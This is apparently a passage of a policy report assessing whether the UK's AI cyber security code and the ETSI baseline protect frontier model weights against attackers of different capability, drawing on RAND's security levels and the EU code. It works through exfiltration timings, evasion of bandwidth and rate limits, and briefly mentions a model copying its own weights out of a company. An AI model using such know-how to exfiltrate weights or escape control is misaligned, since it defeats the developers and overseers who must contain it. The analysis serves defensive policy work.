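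Most safeguards that the developer adds later, such as account bans and filters on dangerous requests, also do not apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere. Running a model also costs far less than training it. RAND's figures at the time were a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to process about 750 words.

However, the harm from a theft may fade over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), also published by RAND, describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. If others could build an equivalent model two years later, the thief has gained only a two-year lead. That lead could matter very little or a great deal, depending on what the model can do. This uncertainty is probably the weakest point in the case for the most expensive defences.

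Valuable weights are likely to attract more capable attackers too. The main example in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a company close to automating AI research. Its best model might be worth more for developing the next one than for serving customers, and the paper argues that states would have strong incentives to steal it. This is a reasonable inference from the model's value, but not an observation of what states are doing.

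RAND has better evidence that states could mount such an operation. It cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that North Korea allegedly spends around $400 million to $800 million on such operations. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security.

The argument most relevant to the Code is that "secure" means little until somebody specifies the attacker. One developer may mean that its weights are safe from a lone hacker with $10,000, and another that they are safe from an intelligence service. RAND warns that organisations left to define their own needs can reach "wildly different conceptions" of strong security. It considers this reasonable when an organisation mainly risks its own money, as many of the small firms covered by the Code do, but it is concerned about organisations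 whose failure would harm many other people.

Naming an attacker also makes a security claim easier to test. A developer that claims it can stop OC3 attackers can hire ten experienced professionals to spend several months trying to steal the weights, and if they succeed, the claim is false. If the same test succeeded against a developer that claims only to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", as Principle 2 of the Code requires, the developer could reply that the testers were more skilled than any attacker it had to stop.

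### How much depends on expert judgement

RAND's class boundaries are round numbers, and RAND calls them thresholds along a continuum. An operation costing slightly under $1 million differs little from one costing slightly more. Budgets are also a poor guide to what a state can do, because a state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND recognises this and encourages readers to adjust the classes to the threats they expect.

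The feasibility scores are also rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or general comments instead of numbers. The scores are meant to represent a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. Experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, spying and the two highest classes, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that a frontier developer has most reason to worry about.

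RAND's rule for assigning measures also doesn't account for how many attempts a developer should expect, although RAND notes that the overall chance of success rises with the number of attempts. RAND treats a route with a score of 1 as infeasible, but this score can mean a nearly 20% chance of success per operation. If ten groups each had an independent 15% chance, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time.

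The biggest gap is in the evidence that the measures would stop the attackers they are meant for. RAND's lists are experts' estimates of the minimum needed at each level. RAND did not build a system at each level and test it against the matching class of attacker. The experts also disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the RAND SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation.

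Testing could settle some of this for the lower levels, because a large company can afford to imitate an OC3 attack, but nobody can hire an OC5 team. The absence of known thefts would also prove little, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that has implemented every RAND SL4 measure can reasonably say that it has followed expert advice for stopping OC4 attackers, but not that anyone has shown the measures to work.

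A company could also work through the lists just to comply and neglect a weakness specific to its own systems. RAND warns that this can happen with any very prescriptive framework, and describes its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

These are good reasons not to treat a RAND level as a guarantee, but weaker reasons to leave attackers out of a standard. DSIT and ETSI also relied on judgement when they chose their provisions. A standard could specify the attackers it is meant to protect against without copying RAND's boundaries or lists of measures.

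### Work since 2024

RAND has kept the five attacker classes but renamed the levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) calls them "weight security levels", or WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from five matching levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. The report draws on consultations with 20 experts and identifies 44 routes by which insights can leak.

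Insights are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's memories. An employee can give away an important technique in a casual conversation, which no limit on network speed would prevent. A thief who steals weights has a working model immediately, but stolen insights may be more valuable in the long run because they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Only a thief with enough computers, data and engineers can train those models. A developer that protected only its weights could therefore lose much of its lead.

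Other work has focused on making RAND SL5 possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In *Security*, a conference talk that May, its co-lead Thiergart (2025) said that the group had about 40 members and wanted US developers to be able to deploy RAND SL5 within three years. By March 2026, the task force had a technical group of 100 people and a preliminary draft of a standard.

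In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's description of an OC5 operation, including the 1,000 people and the $1 billion budget. They want developers to have the option of RAND SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised hardware. They wrote the draft as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

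The draft design keeps the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, computers with direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data prevents anyone from sending out the weights. Anything too large to send within that limit has to leave on encrypted physical media, such as a drive.

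These restrictions could be very costly for a company that trains a model across several sites, and the draft acknowledges that such training may become infeasible. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in outside data. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections. The draft gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on a separate processor for part of their security.

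Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though it notes that this does not necessarily mean they endorse it. Besides theft by outsiders, the draft covers a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, which it treats as a kind of insider. It says many of the defences against states should also work against such a model.

RAND has also worked on how to run a model for users without exposing its weights, a problem it said in 2024 needed more research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility with one-way data connections and strictly separated parts. RAND thinks developers could build it with proven technology, but its limited connectivity and fixed software make it unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

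### The EU asks developers to name their attackers

The governance proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could tighten security requirements as AI becomes more capable, and gives RAND's security levels as an example. The EU has adopted a milder version, in which the developer chooses which attackers to defend against.

This version is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting and released the code on 10 July 2025. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, providers must "specify the threat actors their security mitigations are intended to protect against", including insiders. The drafters call this the developer's Security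 Goal.

The goal has to cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, plus any other attackers the developer expects. State attackers are not on the compulsory list, so a developer has to include a foreign intelligence service only if the developer itself expects that service to target its weights. The list also does not specify how capable the non-state attackers are, so they could be anything from a hobbyist to a criminal gang with $1 million.

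The chapter is more specific about insiders. ASIS International lists four requirements:

- background checks on staff and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased model weights or the systems that manage them
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- isolated environments around models, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out
- checks for signs of tampering in the training data.

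The chapter applies to far fewer companies than the UK Code does, because it covers only providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU code as a tool to help industry comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

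The Security Goal resembles draft provision 3.1.2, which DSIT removed from the UK Code, but is stronger because it connects the named attackers to the defences. The chapter also requires regular independent security reviews. A developer can still set itself an easy goal, but outside reviewers can test its defences against the attackers it names.

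## The case for a common floor with stricter rules for a few developers

A single list of requirements for everyone is compatible with requirements based on the attacker's capabilities if the two serve different purposes. The common list protects thousands of organisations from easy attacks. A second, stricter set applies only to the few developers whose models a capable attacker might spend years trying to steal.

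This was roughly the UK government's plan in January 2025. DSIT published the Code as a baseline for all AI, and in the same document its minister promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" behind the most powerful AI. The planned law would build on promises companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits and strengthen the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In the Call for Views, two months before Labour won the July 2024 election, the Conservative government had already referred to its case for "targeted binding measures" on developers of highly capable general-purpose systems.

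With a common floor in place, the stricter rules for frontier developers need to cover only what the floor leaves out, such as defences against a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors could realistically visit a handful of companies, but not every business with a chatbot. The government would still have to decide who counts as a frontier developer, but a mistake would do less harm because the floor would still apply to a company just below the threshold.

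One weakness is that a thief who cannot get into a well-defended developer may target a smaller company that works for it, such as a contractor that tests its models. That contractor might only have to meet the floor. The stricter rules would therefore have to make the developer responsible for its suppliers' security too, or bar it from giving them access to the weights.

### How the UK's codes fit together

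DSIT describes its voluntary codes as "modular". The Cyber Governance Code sets expectations for every organisation that uses digital technology, and separate codes cover software, AI and certain other products. According to the UK government, the codes become more specific to a product or field "due to the increasing risk and evolving threat landscape". An organisation works out which codes it needs based on what it does and which technologies it uses or makes.

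Since DSIT expects organisations covered by the AI code to follow the governance and software codes too, the combinations are as follows:

| Organisation | Codes it should follow |
|---|---|
| Firm that uses computers but no AI, and sells no software | Governance |
| Shop with a chatbot bought from a supplier | Governance, software, relevant parts of AI |
| Small company that builds its own AI model | Governance, software, AI |
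| Frontier developer | Governance, software, AI |

The last two rows are the same. An extra code applies to a company when it starts to build AI, but no further code applies when its model becomes valuable enough to interest a foreign state. The modular approach therefore varies advice by type of technology and does not by itself provide stricter rules for frontier developers.

The Code would be a convenient place to add stricter rules for frontier developers. DSIT already expects organisations to consider whether they should follow further codes on specific products. A code for frontier weights could be added to these, and organisations without such weights could ignore it. Some respondents to the consultation found the number of codes confusing, though this was one of the less common complaints. DSIT replied that it was working with other officials to give industry a consistent message.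 One more code for a handful of large companies would probably not add much to the confusion.

### Stricter security for critical organisations

In other areas of cyber security, the UK already treats critical organisations differently from others. Cyber Essentials covers only the most common attacks. The Cyber Assessment Framework helps critical organisations, such as electricity and water suppliers, assess the cyber risks to their essential functions. A Cyber Essentials certificate alone would not show that a power company is safe from attacks by a foreign state.

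The framework also allows for different levels of threat. Government departments use either its baseline profile or its enhanced one, each of which sets the outcomes a system should achieve. The enhanced profile is for systems that are more critical or more likely to attract capable attackers. It comes closer than the Code to specifying an attacker, but is much less specific than RAND's attacker classes.

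Some of the stricter rules are set in law. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations have required operators of essential services to protect their systems since 2018, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend those regulations. In the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, published on *Parallel Parliament*, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government had chosen to focus on services whose failure would pose an "imminent threat to life", and that the Bill's scope was therefore "tight". He added that other businesses should still do a great deal to protect themselves.

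The same argument for a common floor with stricter rules above it applies to hospitals and power stations. An organisation belongs in the upper group because of the harm its failure would do to other people, and the theft of a dangerous model could also harm many people outside the company. The comparison is imperfect because everyone notices a power cut at once, while the harm from stolen weights might come much later or not at all. It would also be harder to agree on which developers belong in the upper group than on which power stations do.

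### What the UK has said about frontier weights

The UK has addressed the security of frontier model weights directly, but only in voluntary documents. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a policy paper on practices that frontier companies could adopt, including security controls such as those protecting model weights.

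Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same month as the draft code. They agreed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

This promise suits frontier developers better than the Code in two respects. It clearly covers unreleased models, so a company could not argue that an internal research model is exempt. It also identifies one kind of attacker, the insider. However, the companies promised only to invest, with no minimum amount or level of protection. A company could keep the promise by doubling a very small security budget. The wording also does not distinguish between a lone hacker and an intelligence service.

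DSIT intended the promised law to build on the Seoul commitments, so the law might have turned this commitment into a requirement with a definite level of protection. But DSIT did not say that weight security would be one of the binding requirements.

### What happened to the promised law

The commitment was vague from the start. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. DSIT used firmer wording in January 2025 and said it expected the proposals to reduce "current regulatory uncertainty for AI developers".

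The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A month later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 12 October, Narayan, by then AI minister, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office also published his appeal to AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Withholding a system would do little to protect its weights, since a thief can also steal an unreleased model.

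On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". They pointed out that the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants an AI safety and security bill in the next parliamentary session, together with a separate regulator. The regulator would have powers during development as well as after release, and could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and stop a deployment.

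Even this bill might not do much to protect weights. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, and none of the headings is about theft. The closest is the lack of controls on internal deployment, training and containment, since measures that stop an AI system from escaping could also make it harder to steal. Another heading covers irreversible release, which is mainly a problem when developers publish weights on purpose. A government could therefore act on all ten gaps and still leave the protection of weights from a foreign intelligence service to the voluntary Code.

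The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the subject with a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. According to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), he had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient. He wanted to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists four safeguards he proposed, of which the closest to weight security is that AI should be "kept out of the hands of bad actors". Almost any government could accept that aim without changing its rules. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Neither outlet mentions a frontier bill among his plans. More than two years after the King's Speech, the upper layer of stricter rules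 was still a proposal.

The limited reach of British law is a serious reason for caution. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the firms behind the most advanced models are headquartered in the US or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for weights stored in Britain, or for companies that want to sell there, but a thief could look for a less protected copy elsewhere.

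Strict conditions might also make companies slower to offer their models in the UK. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot have caused the 7%. A rule about guarding weights also need not change the product or delay its release, although a company might respond by keeping its weights out of the country.

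### Whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill fills the gap

The government introduced this Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It was still not law at the beginning of December 2026. It could affect frontier developers through their data centres, their customers and a late amendment on AI.

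The Bill's effect on data centres is the most certain. ITPro reports that it will bring them under the rules for essential services, and that operators will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher penalties. A frontier developer that keeps weights in a British data centre should benefit. But the operator of a rented data centre mainly controls the building, the power and the network, while the developer controls the accounts and software through which an intruder is likely to reach the weights. Narayan also justified the Bill by the consequences of disruption to essential services, but someone can copy a model without disrupting anything.

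The second route is indirect. According to a UK government factsheet, regulators will be able to designate "critical suppliers" to essential and digital services, and these suppliers will then have mandatory security duties. *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by the law firm Travers Smith, cites the government's examples of companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. The firm argues that an AI developer could also qualify if an energy company or data centre used its model.

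That seems possible, especially if a hospital or power company came to depend on a single model. But the regulator would choose the developer because of its importance to that customer. A developer with a more dangerous model and no such customer might escape designation, even though its weights would be more important to protect.

The government tabled the amendment on 19 October, and accounts of it differ. Smith describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, describes narrower powers in *Cyber security*, written after MPs had debated the Bill in late November. He writes that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would report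 near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

The two accounts may be compatible, since inspections and tests are ways of gathering information. If Miller is right about what triggers the powers, the clause might apply to a model that copied its own weights out of a company, but probably not to a spy who copied them. In either case, the government would investigate after the weights had left the company. None of these three routes requires a frontier developer to show beforehand that its weights are safe from a particular class of attacker.

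### When only the floor exists

Without stricter rules for frontier developers, people may mistake the baseline for everything those developers should do. A frontier developer could truthfully tell a customer or a minister that it meets the national code and the European Standard for AI security. Someone who did not know that DSIT had planned a second set of rules might reasonably conclude that the developer's model weights were well protected. The Code might also make legislation seem less urgent, because ministers can point to it when MPs ask what they are doing about AI security.

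There is little evidence that either of these things has happened. *Guardrails for growth*, which was written by MPs, clearly does not treat existing measures as enough. The disagreement within the government that Breese describes explains the delay more directly than the existence of a voluntary code does. But the risk of false reassurance remains, and it grows as more buyers ask suppliers for a recognised standard.

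Defenders of the Code can reply that a floor is better than nothing, and recent attacks strengthen their case. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used AI models with ordinary hacking tools to find and exploit weaknesses in internet-connected systems. According to the NCSC, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, although the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave attackers no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The floor's basic measures are sensible defences against such attacks.

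The reply is a convincing reason to keep the Code, but not to leave out the second layer. A developer that fixes every well-known weakness is safer from automated attacks but may still have an employee who would copy the weights for money. Frontier developers that sign the EU's code of practice already have stricter commitments on insiders and named attackers than the UK asks for, but the UK has no equivalent to apply to those that do not sign.

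## What the baseline asks for model weights, attacker by attacker

Comparing the baseline's 72 provisions with the ways a thief could reach model weights gives a rough idea of which attackers it would stop. Only one provision mentions weights, and about a dozen others protect them indirectly.

### The provision on weights

Provision 5.2.1-4.2 of ETSI's standard requires that Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or model weights "could be confidential". A developer that keeps its weights private therefore has to give them some protection. The requirement doesn't cover published weights, which is sensible because anyone can download them.

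The provision does not require a specific protection, such as encryption, or a specific result, such as stopping outsiders from copying the files. One developer could meet it by setting a few access rules and another by using an isolated network and armed guards, as long as each could argue that its choice was proportionate.

The provision on weights applies only to Developers, but other organisations may hold the weights too. A hospital that runs a licensed copy of a private model on its own servers, for example, is a System Operator. A more general provision applies to it instead, requiring System Operators to have processes and tools to "secure their assets". A frontier developer that rents computers from a cloud company is still responsible for its weights, but the baseline only recommends that its contract with the cloud company support the provisions on infrastructure.

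The draft code of May 2024 contained no such provision. Its glossary compared weights to adjustable dials, and a note on checking outside suppliers suggested scanning or isolating other companies' weights before using them, since such files can carry malicious code. The draft therefore addressed the risk of loading malicious weights, but not the risk of theft.

The provision first appeared in the final Code of January 2025. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) explains in one sentence that DSIT added it to recognise the "potential confidentiality" of training data and weights. Of the 104 people and organisations that answered the question about Principle 5, 88% supported including the principle, and 56 wrote comments. Many comments proposed new provisions, but DSIT did not report whether any asked for one on weights or for something stronger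 than "proportionate protections".

### What else changed after the draft

The consultation also changed two other provisions that matter for weights. The draft required Developers and System Operators to "adopt appropriate access controls" for their models, data and training systems. The final version requires them to "evaluate" their access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures". Under a literal reading, a company could comply by listing good measures without ever introducing them. An assessor would probably not accept this, especially as another provision requires tools to secure assets, but the draft's wording was harder to dispute.

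DSIT said it had shortened this provision to focus it on AI. It removed a reference to "essential cyber security practices" and its footnote recommending Cyber Essentials. It also removed a footnote with examples of access controls, including encrypting stored data and watching for suspicious changes outside office hours. Neither footnote created a requirement, but they gave readers some idea of what DSIT had in mind.

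The other change narrows the requirement for separate environments. The draft required them for research and for places where "production models are developed and/or accessed", while the final version requires dedicated environments only for developing and tuning models. The final version is stronger in one way, because technical controls must now enforce the separation and the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access it needs. But once a company releases a model, the servers that answer customers must also hold copies of the weights, and those servers are not clearly part of a development environment.

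### The provisions that protect weights indirectly

Most of the indirect protections are requirements, but they leave important details to the developer. The numbers are those of EN 304 223.

| Provision | Measure | Force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1 | Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets | Shall | Whether to list every copy of the weights |
| 5.2.1-2 | Have processes and tools to track and secure assets | Shall | How secure the assets must be |
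| 5.2.2-1 | Evaluate access controls and identify measures | Shall | Whether to introduce the measures |
| 5.2.2-2 | Control attacks through the API, the interface that lets customers' software use the model | Shall | Which controls, and how strict |
| 5.2.2-3 | Use dedicated development environments with least privilege | Shall | Servers that run the finished model |
| 5.1.2-4 | Assess the risks of outside components | Shall | What level of risk is acceptable |
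| 5.2.3-1 | Follow secure software supply chain processes | Shall | Which processes, and whether to check hardware |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test the security of released models | Shall | Unreleased models |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers | Should | How skilled and persistent they should be |
| 5.2.5-4 | Check whether outputs allow reverse engineering | Should | What to do if they do |
| 5.4.2-1 | Log system and user actions | Shall | Which actions, and how long to keep the logs |
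| 5.4.2-2 | Analyse the logs | Should | How often, and how quickly to respond |
| 5.5.1-2 | Securely delete data when retiring a model | Shall | Whether "applicable data" includes the weights |

A large model rarely exists as a single file in one place. The developer saves versions during training, makes backups and copies the finished weights to each group of servers that runs the model. A thief needs only one of these copies. An inventory that lists the model but not its copies might still count as an inventory, but it would not help the security team find an unguarded old backup.

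When a company retires a model, the baseline requires it to securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision does not mention weights, though a sensible company would include them. Companies also commonly keep an old model for research or in case the new one fails, and a model in storage may receive less attention than one in use.

The requirement to test security covers only models that a company releases to System Operators or end-users. A developer could train its most capable model and use it internally for months, and this provision would not require the developer to test its protection of the weights. Other requirements, such as access control, would still apply if the standard covers the model at all.

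Two broader provisions mostly do not cover theft. One requires developers to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. Copying a file of weights does not manipulate the model, so it falls outside the definition.

Developers must also analyse threats to their systems. The standard recommends that they consider AI-specific attacks and gives three examples: data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). All three concern training data, not theft of the model. The duty covers threats in general, so a careful developer would still include theft, but one that worked only from the examples would miss it.

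### What the guides recommend

The guides that accompany the Code and the ETSI standard are more detailed. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for four kinds of organisation: a business that builds a chatbot on another company's model, a medium-sized firm with a fraud detection system, a technology company that sells access to its own large language model, and a small organisation that develops an openly available one. Sotiropoulos is a security architect at the IT company Kainos, and DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed his drafts. The version ETSI (2025) published has largely the same examples.

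The technology company is the closest of the four to a frontier developer. For weights, both guides refer readers to the advice on sensitive data, which recommends encrypting stored models, limiting access by role, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and automatic alerts about unusual access to weights. Elsewhere, the guides suggest that the company keep its weights in isolated storage, a "separate dedicated enclave", as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends.

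A developer that followed this advice would be much safer than one that read only the 72 provisions. The enclave is the most ambitious suggestion and resembles the isolated weight storage that RAND introduces at SL4. However, the guides don't specify how isolated the enclave should be, who may enter it or how data may leave.

The guides also apply one list to very different companies. For access to sensitive data, the advice to the technology company, which sells one of the world's most capable models, is "Same as in the ML Fraud Detection example". That example is a medium-sized firm that detects card fraud, and the technology company's weights may be worth far more to a thief. The same part of the guides gives advice about spotting unusually large downloads only to the small organisation, which has little reason to worry about losing its weights because its model is openly available.

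According to ETSI's guide, poor protection of training data or weights can lead to intellectual property theft, exposure of confidential information and breaches of regulations. These are mainly losses to the developer. A developer that planned its defences from this list might overlook the harm a thief could do to others with a dangerous model.

The advice on incidents has a similar gap. Developers and System Operators must create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. Sotiropoulos suggests that the technology company plan for overload, misuse and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety rules), but his examples do not include stolen weights. Restoring an earlier, safe version of a system can repair a poisoned model, but it does not affect a stolen copy on someone else's computers.

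Both guides are optional, and Sotiropoulos notes that organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. A company without multifactor authentication could therefore still claim to meet the standard, though it might struggle to defend that choice to an assessor.

### Copying a model through its API

The baseline is most specific about model extraction, a kind of copying that does not require breaking in. Sotiropoulos defines it as recreating or approximating a private model by "querying it and analysing its outputs". A common method is distillation, in which the attacker sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

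Distillation gives the attacker a new model that imitates the original's behaviour, usually less well, rather than the original weights. The attacker still needs computers and a model to train. But an attacker with a customer account can distil the model from anywhere, so keeping the weights on an isolated network does not prevent it.

The baseline requires any Developer that offers an API to have controls against attacks made through it, for example a limit on how often someone can use the model, which slows reverse engineering. In the draft, Developers were only asked to consider such limits, although it already required "appropriate controls" on APIs. The baseline also recommends checking whether the model's outputs would let customers reverse engineer non-public parts of the model.

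How much a rate limit helps depends on the number and how the developer applies it. ETSI's guide suggests a limit of "X requests per minute per user" and leaves X for the developer to choose. Suppose the limit is 60 requests a minute and an attacker wants 10 million answers. This would take almost four months with one account, but less than three hours with 1,000 accounts, all staying within the limit.

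The guide therefore also recommends software that looks for unusual behaviour, such as sudden spikes in repetitive questions. This can help to connect the same attacker's accounts, but a patient attacker can vary the questions and spread them over several weeks. A developer would probably also need to check who its customers are and look for shared payment details or similar patterns across accounts. The baseline doesn't require either of these checks, but both would be reasonable ways to meet its requirement to control attacks through the API.

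Stricter controls also affect honest customers. A company using a model to process a million documents may look like someone collecting answers to train another model. The developer can ask that customer what it is doing, but it cannot cut everyone's limit to a few questions a day without ruining the product. The baseline is right to leave the exact limit to the developer, since one that suits a small chatbot would make a large commercial service useless.

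### Routes to the weights themselves

The baseline is much less specific about attackers who want the weight files themselves. The table below matches the main routes of attack with the baseline's provisions and some of RAND's measures. The pairings are this report's own, not RAND's or ETSI's. The table omits the provision on weights, which could apply to every route except copying through the API, because that provision does not specify any measures.

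| Route | Closest provisions | RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords or other credentials | 5.2.2-1 on access control and 5.2.2-3 on least privilege (both "shall") | Multifactor authentication (RAND SL1), weights kept only on servers (RAND SL2), approval by several people (RAND SL3) |
| Flaws in the developer's software | None specific to its own servers | Regular updates (RAND SL1), two independent security layers (RAND SL3) |
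| Insiders | 5.2.2-3 on least privilege ("shall") | Insider threat programme (RAND SL3), tests of employees' integrity (RAND SL4), supervised access for everyone (RAND SL5) |
| Supply chain | 5.1.2-4 on outside components, 5.1.2-7 on outside providers and 5.2.3-1 on software (all "shall") | Strict limits on suppliers (RAND SL5) |
| Physical access | None | Guarded data centres (RAND SL2) |
| Hardware and side channels | None | Confidential computing (RAND SL4), protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence (RAND SL5) |
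| Copying through the API | 5.2.2-2 on API controls ("shall") and 5.2.5-4 on outputs ("should") | RAND's levels are for theft of the weights themselves |

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as changes in a computer's power use that reveal something about the data it is processing. Exploiting one usually takes special skill and often physical access, so side channels are mainly a concern with the most capable attackers.

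The entry for software flaws reflects the scope of the baseline's principle on security updates, which covers updates to the AI system that Developers provide to System Operators and end-users. The principle does not specifically require a developer to update the laptops, file servers and network equipment through which a thief might reach the weights.

A search of the 72 provisions confirms the other gaps. None contains the words "vetting", "physical", "encryption", "hardware" or "bandwidth", or describes the corresponding protections in other words. The provisions also do not mention confidential computing or limits on outgoing data. They require checks on outside providers but not on the developer's own staff.

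Some of these measures arguably belong outside the baseline, because locked server rooms and checks on new staff are ordinary security that a company might manage under DSIT's other codes or ISO/IEC 27001.

This explains well why the basics are missing, but not why the baseline omits measures that are useful mainly for protecting very valuable weights. A general code for software vendors is unlikely to include a limit on how quickly a terabyte of weights can leave a company's network.

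### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, take up about one terabyte. Dividing this size by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the shortest time in which a thief could copy the weights over the network.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
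| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the whole model in one evening. At 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, even using the entire connection continuously. Using only a tenth of the connection to avoid attention would take about two and a half years.

The extra time is of little use if nobody is watching for a theft. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undetected for years, so even 93 days might not be enough for a developer with poor monitoring. A limit works best when the security team also checks outgoing data and can cut the connection quickly.

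A capable attacker could respond in several ways:

- **Making the files smaller.** Storing each parameter as a 4-bit number would halve the time to about 46 days. The model might perform slightly worse, but a thief may not mind.
- **Using several exits.** If ten sites each have a copy and a connection of 1 megabit per second, an attacker inside all of them could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in just over nine days.
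- **Finding a copy outside the limit.** A forgotten backup or a contractor's server may have a much faster connection.
- **Carrying the weights out.** A terabyte fits on a drive small enough for a pocket, so a dishonest employee who can connect one to the right machine does not need the network.

Some of these responses are much harder than an ordinary download. Breaking into ten sites takes more people and creates more chances of discovery, and sending someone into a data centre risks arrest. A limit can therefore help even against attackers who know about it, but only when combined with a complete inventory, physical security and staff checks.

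The main drawback is the effect on legitimate work. If 100,000 people use a model at once, and each receives 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at four bytes per token, their answers alone need about 160 megabits per second. A thief who controlled all of a connection just fast enough for them could take the weights in 14 hours. Images and video would need far more capacity.

The developer could divide this service among 100 separate groups of servers, each with a connection of 1.6 megabits per second. Stealing the weights from any one group would then take about 58 days. But the developer would have 100 copies to protect, and an intruder who got into every group could steal a different part from each and again finish in 14 hours.

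A strict limit is much easier to apply to a model that only a few researchers use. It may also be most valuable there, since a company's newest and most capable model is often unreleased. Under the baseline, the company could keep that model on a server with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection if it considered its other protections proportionate.

### Which attackers the requirements would stop

DSIT expects anyone who adheres to the Code to follow at least all of its "shall" provisions. The estimates below are for an imaginary developer that meets each of these requirements in the weakest way it could reasonably defend, ignores every recommendation and does nothing else to protect its weights. They are the author's own judgement, based on RAND's attacker classes. A developer that conforms to the standard may do much more, and any real frontier developer almost certainly does.

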